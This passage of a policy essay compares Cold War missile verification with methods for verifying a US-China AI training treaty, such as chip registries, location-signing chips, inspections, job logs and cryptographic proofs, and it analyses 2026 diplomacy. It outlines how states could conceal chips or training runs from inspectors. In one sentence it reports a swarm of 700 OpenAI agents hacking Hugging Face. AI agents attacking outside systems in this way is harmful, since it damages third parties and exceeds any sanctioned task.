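| Satellites and electricity data | Where large data centres are, and their rough size | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Chip registry | Who owns how many chips | Smuggled chips |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Chips without the feature, or with a stolen key |
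| Visits to data centres | How many chips there are and how they are connected | Undeclared sites |
| Records of computing jobs | Which jobs ran, and perhaps their code and data | Jobs left off the record |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether a particular claim is true | Computers that the proof does not cover |
| Inspectors inside companies | Nearly everything, including training methods | Secret projects elsewhere |

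Large data centres are about as hard to hide as missile silos. The chips in a cluster of 10,000 H100s draw seven megawatts, excluding cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a cluster of that size as detectable by outsiders, but that assessment rests on a single analysis, and there is little research on active concealment. Such a cluster could reach the treaty's cap in 28 hours, so a government relying on satellites would have to be confident of finding much smaller clusters.

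In a statement discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A silo also has only one use, whereas a data centre can run a model for customers one day and train a forbidden one the next.

A chip registry would rely on sales records, which is practical because so few factories make advanced chips. It would show who had bought the chips but nothing about anyone's models. The main gap in the registry would be smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, any of which could be missing from the registry.

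Newer chips could help by reporting their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server's message must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think some checks on where chips are, who uses them and what for could be ready in about a year.

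Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them. They might also be able to tell whether the chips are training a model without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could exchange enough data to answer users but not the much larger amounts needed to train one model across many groups. Of all these methods, this comes closest to the covers on New START warheads, because it checks how the chips are used without revealing how the model works. Companies may still object to foreign inspectors. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

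A data centre could log all its computing to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. The other side would check the log by rerunning parts of some jobs. This would require moving the code and data to a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that flows in and out of a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence without requiring a processor that both sides trusted.

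Cryptography might avoid most of the exposure. Lawfare describes a method in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data, then shows the other only the result and proof that it used the right program and data. A company could in principle use this method to prove that a training run stayed below the cap without revealing the model. Dong says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

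If anything like this had existed for missiles, Khrushchev could have proved that he had met a ceiling without revealing where his launchers were. But a proof about one computer does not cover others that its owner has hidden, so somebody would still have to look for undeclared chips. The hardware may also not be secure enough. Some Nvidia chips can already run approved code in a sealed area, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a fairly optimistic assessment that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

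### What nobody can take back

In 1962, a government that regretted showing inspectors a missile base could build another one, slowly and at great cost, but a government that reveals an AI training method cannot make a rival forget it. AI methods normally go out of date quickly, which limits the damage from revealing them, but a treaty that slowed research would also keep the revealed methods valuable for longer.

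Losing a model's weights would be worse than losing a missile design, because a country that steals the design still needs factories to build the missile. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, and that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. That makes it reasonable to keep weights out of any exchange of information, as the staged path does.

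Copying also makes it hard to reverse a violation. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched both countries destroy their missiles, but according to Barnett, nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, since ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips. Hidden copies of a dangerous model would pose the same problem as the hidden bombs that Moscow described in 1955.

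If somebody trains a dangerous model during stage two, a cap in stage four will come too late to prevent it, and governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model. This is an argument against spending too long on transparency alone. Barnett recommends tracking chips and sharing information now so that limits remain possible later. That is sensible, but it preserves the option only if governments act before a dangerous model exists, and they may not know in advance when that will be.

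### Sampling declared data centres

The zonal inspection method that the United States proposed in 1962 would suit a count of chips. Each country would declare how many chips it had in each data centre, and the other would choose which centres to visit. Nobody could move 100,000 chips, with their cooling and power supply, in the hours before the inspectors arrived. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar method for chip sales, in which foreign inspectors would check a sample of the records.

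Random visits would be a poor way to find out what the chips were doing, because a training run can finish within days and leave only a file, whereas a missile in an unopened zone will probably still be there next year. An operator who heard that inspectors were coming could also stop the run and continue it elsewhere. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, so sealing a zone would have to include sealing its data cables.

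Training spread over many sites causes another problem. Under the detection formula for zones, a government that hid missiles in more places was more likely to be caught. But a government that divided a forbidden training run among 20 data centres might be harder to catch, because inspectors at each one could see only a job small enough to be legal.

Sampling the records would probably work better. The operator could log every job and hand over a sealed copy before knowing which entries the other side would choose to check. Suppose the log has 10,000 entries and 100 are false. Checking 100 entries at random would find at least one false entry about 64 per cent of the time, and checking 300 would find one about 95 per cent of the time. The remaining entries would stay sealed, much as zones not selected for inspection would have stayed closed.

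The 1962 scheme also included a search for undeclared weapons, which sampling declared sites or records does not replace. A similar search could find a large secret data centre, but 16 H100s fit in two servers, which somebody could drive out of the zone in a van.

### A small permitted reserve

The draft AI treaty makes a small allowance, as Gromyko's umbrella did, by leaving clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The umbrella was meant as a deterrent, but this allowance is supposed to be too small to matter, because such a cluster would need two years to reach the cap.

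Unlike a missile in its silo, this allowance would become more powerful over time. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by at least a factor of three each year, and Barnett cites estimates as high as 60. At the lower rate, 16 chips could do after two years what 144 could do at the start, and after five years they could do the work of nearly 3,900. The draft would lower the thresholds when necessary and ban the research behind these gains, so the allowance would be safe only if inspectors could also enforce the research ban. Someone could also connect 625 of these clusters to get 10,000 chips.

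The chips in monitored data centres are closer to what Gromyko proposed. Their owners could keep using them to run existing models, and if one country cheated, the others would still have the hardware to respond. Inspectors would stay on site, as Tsarapkin had offered to allow at the launching pads. But a country with 100,000 monitored H100s could break the cap about three hours after expelling the inspectors, far less time than it would need to expand an arsenal of ten missiles to a thousand.

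Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but accept it because getting rid of the chips would also end the safe uses of AI. Their draft would require a country that withdrew to surrender or disable its large clusters during a 12-month notice period, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

It is also unclear how much protection the reserve would give. Ten missiles can destroy several cities even if the enemy has fifteen. But if one country secretly trained a much more capable model, the other might be unable to defend itself even by running many copies of its older models.

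## Which order AI leaders and followers would want

Researchers wrote the AI proposals, so neither the United States nor China has yet had to choose between inspection first and limits first in negotiations. Their statements and actions in 2026 give some idea of what they would ask for. The talks of 1946 to 1962 suggest two rival predictions about the leader (the country ahead in the technology an agreement would restrict) and the follower (the country behind).

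### Two predictions

If the dispute over AI follows the Cold War dispute over missiles, the leader will ask for inspection first, because it has little to fear from a count and worries about what the follower may be hiding. The follower will ask for limits first and call inspection spying, because a count would reveal how weak it is and where it could be attacked.

The reversed prediction starts from what AI inspectors might see. A missile's location is useful mainly to someone who wants to destroy it, but anyone who learns a training method could use it to build a similar model. The leader has the best methods, so it has the most to lose by opening its laboratories. The follower could learn a lot from inspecting them, but would fear a cap that took effect while it was still behind.

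| | Cold War prediction | Reversed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Leader on inspection | Wants it early | Resists it |
| Leader on limits | Accepts them once inspection works | Might accept limits that kept it in front |
| Follower on inspection | Resists it until limits are binding | Welcomes it |
| Follower on limits | Wants them early | Resists any that would freeze its place |

The events of 1946 and 1947 partly support both predictions. Baruch's insistence on control before disarmament fits the Cold War prediction, as does Moscow's demand for a ban first. But the other prediction fits Washington's plan to release its bomb-making secrets last, as well as Moscow's request to learn industrial methods and its later push for early inspection of atomic plants.

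Each government wanted inspection to begin with the other's secrets. In AI, the leader might be glad to count the follower's chips but reluctant to let inspectors into its own laboratories, while the follower might want inspectors in the leader's laboratories but not want its own chips counted. Both predictions could then be right, but about different kinds of inspection.

The kind of limit matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader's AI data centres draw 20 gigawatts and the follower's draw 8.

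| Limit | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new data centres | 20 | 8 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Each country adds 2 gigawatts a year for three years | 26 | 14 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 8 gigawatts | 8 | 8 | 1 to 1 |

A follower has good reason to resist a freeze and welcome an equal ceiling, much as the Soviet Union resisted the 1964 freeze and favored the Gromyko umbrella. A cap on training is harder to classify. It sets the same limit for everyone, but the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so whoever had the best models when it took effect would keep that advantage.

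### How far behind China is

The United States is ahead in AI models, but by much less than it was in missiles in 1961. Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind at the cutting edge. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

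Both estimates leave out unreleased models. If American laboratories have much stronger models in reserve, the gap is larger than estimated, and inspectors could tell Beijing how large it is.

The gap in chips seems wider. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that China is trying to build its own chips and is "probably many years behind". He had an interest in making American export controls look effective, so his estimate is a rough guide at best.

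Another difference from the Soviet Union is that Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, while Moscow published nothing comparable about its missiles. Anyone can download and test these models, although the weights do not reveal the training data or methods. China therefore has less to hide about the models it releases, but it may still want to hide how many chips it has and how it got them. A full count could expose smuggled chips and help Washington see where to tighten its controls, so China has some of the same reasons for secrecy about chips that Khrushchev had about missiles.

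### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, written before the talks began, warned that they would be vulnerable to concerns over intent, access, verification and security.

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led those negotiations. After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another dialogue to be held in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the subject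 "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident.

The United States had proposed the alert system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system requires only that both countries acknowledge they are vulnerable, and that strategic trust does not have to come first. He thought it could help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Earlier direct lines have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

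This is transparency without limits on AI, and the leader asked for it, so it fits the Cold War prediction to some extent. But a government chooses what to report through a channel, whereas inspectors can find things it would rather not report. The leader may also have more to report. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, and Washington would have had to issue any official warning about that.

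On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had recommended a similar, limited exchange about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. It considers frontier safety research better established in the United States than in China, so the Americans would probably teach more than they learned. Tests for dangerous capabilities reveal less than training records do, so they may be an easy place for a leader to start.

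A week after Bessent's speech, officials still had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added in its Russian-language account of the meeting (2026) that Xi wanted closer coordination to prevent AI risks.

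Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day. He said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reports. He did not describe any exchange of testing methods. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The pledge sets a limit without inspection, following the order Gromyko proposed in 1946. Neither prediction explains it very well. Checking it would mean looking inside each country's military command systems, which both governments would surely refuse. The pledge was therefore probably easy to agree on because nobody intended to verify it.

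### What Washington is protecting

American officials have mostly talked about keeping their lead. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. In a post quoted by Stan, Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

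They have also accused China of taking American methods. Before the May summit, Kratsios wrote a memo about "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

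The accusation is strong evidence of what Washington fears, whether or not it is fair. A government that objects to Chinese companies learning from the answers of American models would hardly let Chinese inspectors read the training records. This fits the reversed prediction well. The officials used the accusation to argue for protecting American laboratories, though it could later support a demand to inspect Chinese ones.

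Export controls let Washington limit only the follower, China. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. As long as these controls work, the United States has less reason to accept a treaty that would also bind its own companies. The secret American effort in the 1940s to buy up the world's best uranium served a similar purpose.

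The controls may become less effective. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was developing its own chips. If China succeeds, Washington will have to negotiate for limits that it can now impose without China's agreement.

A common American objection to any slowdown is that China would ignore it and nobody could check. In the remarks above, Trump and Bessent argued instead that the United States should stay ahead. Better verification could ease the worry about cheating, but it would not persuade a government that wants to keep its lead even if China complies. McNamara had a similar reason for opposing deep cuts in 1963, besides his doubts about inspection.

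Some people in the industry treat verification as the problem to solve. The blog post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by amodo, says that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The post argues that such tools would let the US and China slow down without naively trusting each other. A government that objected only to the lack of verification would have good reason to fund work on them.

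### What Beijing has asked for

Chinese officials have asked for general rules more often than for particular limits. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should discuss global rules and standards, according to Xinhua. In a September exchange published by Sputnik's Chinese service, a foreign reporter suggested to a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, that the incident channel followed the narrower American approach. Guo answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua, he added that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through their intergovernmental dialogue.

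This resembles the Soviet habit of asking for agreement on the goal before agreeing on how to enforce it. But Beijing has not proposed anything like Gromyko's ban with a three-month deadline. Almost any government can endorse the goal of human control without giving up any chips.

China seems more worried about limits that would apply to it alone. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. In mid-November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service. This fits the reversed prediction, in which the follower wants access to technology and dislikes a freeze, though a country trying to sell its own models abroad might say the same.

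The officials do not mention inspection in their reported remarks on AI, either to welcome it or to condemn it as spying. That may only mean nobody has asked to inspect anything in China. Moscow complained about espionage in response to specific American demands.

Chinese experts have gone further. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues, including several Chinese researchers, argued that verification could expand cooperation between the two countries. They called for research on methods that both sides could trust, and cautioned that some methods were much less mature than others. In an article for Tsinghua University, Dong also favoured cryptographic proofs that would keep weights and data secret. A more general commentary from Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising.

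These views are encouraging, but the test-ban talks showed that governments can disagree about whether to allow inspections even after their experts agree on how to do them. Scientists from both blocs had agreed on inspections in 1958, but Khrushchev refused them in 1963.

### Private laboratories

Governments owned the missiles they were bargaining over in 1962, but private companies own the leading American AI models in 2026. Washington would therefore be offering to open those companies' secrets to inspection. The companies would worry that anything an inspector learned might reach their American competitors as well as China.

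Some support for limits comes from within the laboratories. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in an essay of 12 September, but also said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Someone who holds both views would want a limit that slowed everybody but preserved the American lead, and would want to be confident that China was obeying it.

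That would favour verification before limits, but with methods that reveal little. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, draws a lesson from how the 1963 test ban avoided intrusive inspection. It suggests starting with records of computing use, followed by hardware that could prove how it had been used without revealing the training process. Companies would probably accept this much more readily than foreign inspectors reading their messages. It would also suit a leader that wanted checks on its rival's chips without revealing its own methods.

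The laboratories matter even for the modest agreements of September, because a government cannot warn another country about an incident that a company has not reported to it. Lim and Kok noted that the alert system lacked private-sector involvement. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the system was easily achievable but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively. He did not expect it to slow the competition much, because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

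### Middle powers and the Manchester Compact

Middle powers took part in the 1962 Geneva talks, and India in particular looked for compromises, but they had no disarmament plan of their own that the two main powers had to answer. Britain is now trying to write such a plan for AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, a proposal set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

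Most of that is transparency, and the part closest to a limit is the principle of human control. Putting transparency before limits suits Britain. It has fewer frontier secrets to expose than the United States and no overall lead to protect, and it would learn about dangers that American and Chinese companies might otherwise keep to themselves. Britain might also accept limits early, because a middle power would give up less under a strict cap than the leader would, but it has little power to make the United States and China do the same.

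China could sign a statement on human control fairly easily, since Xi and Wang have already said much the same. Its response to the independent checks would reveal more about its position. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so it may object to the compact before talks reach the details. Middle powers that rely on American chips or belong to the new supply-chain agreement have a reason not to press Washington hard.

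### Which prediction fits better

The reversed prediction fits the events of 2026 somewhat better. The United States has guarded its methods and has not publicly demanded to inspect Chinese laboratories, while China has objected to limits that would keep it behind. The Cold War prediction is a better fit for the agenda of the talks, where the Americans asked for practical exchanges of information and the Chinese asked for general rules.

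Washington does not fully match either description. Under the reversed prediction, a leader might accept a cap that kept it ahead, but Trump has shown no interest in any negotiated cap. His position is closer to Evangelista's Deadlock, in which a government prefers competition even to an agreement that everyone obeys. In that case, the order of steps would make little difference.

All of this evidence is weak. It comes from one pair of countries over a few months, and much of it is public remarks by Bessent and Chinese spokespeople. Commercial rivalry alone could explain the distillation accusations and the chip controls. Above all, neither government has had to respond to a serious offer of inspection in exchange for limits.

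Such an offer would help distinguish between the predictions fairly quickly. If Washington asked to count Chinese chips and Beijing refused, calling it espionage, the Cold War prediction would look much stronger. The reversed prediction would look much stronger if Beijing offered to open its data centres in return for visits to American laboratories and Washington refused. Each side would probably first ask for inspections that revealed more about the other side than about itself.

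If China took the lead, the United States would have more to learn from Chinese laboratories and fewer unique methods to protect. Amodei's warning suggests that some Americans would then urgently want a cap, perhaps one set at the same level for both countries to remove China's advantage. China might stop publishing the weights of its best models, which would be an early sign that it thought it had more to lose from openness.

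But China would still have a closed political system even if it led, and the Soviet Union resisted inspection of its conventional forces even though it was ahead in them. A Chinese lead might therefore make inspection harder to arrange than it is now, with Americans demanding it more strongly and China having both technical and political reasons to refuse.

A three-month lead could change hands during negotiations, and certainly within the life of a treaty. A government that expected this might prefer terms it could accept whether ahead or behind, such as equal ceilings and checks that don't reveal training methods. Washington has less reason to prefer such terms if Bessent is right that China is many years behind in chips, because American officials may then expect to keep their lead for as long as any agreement would last.
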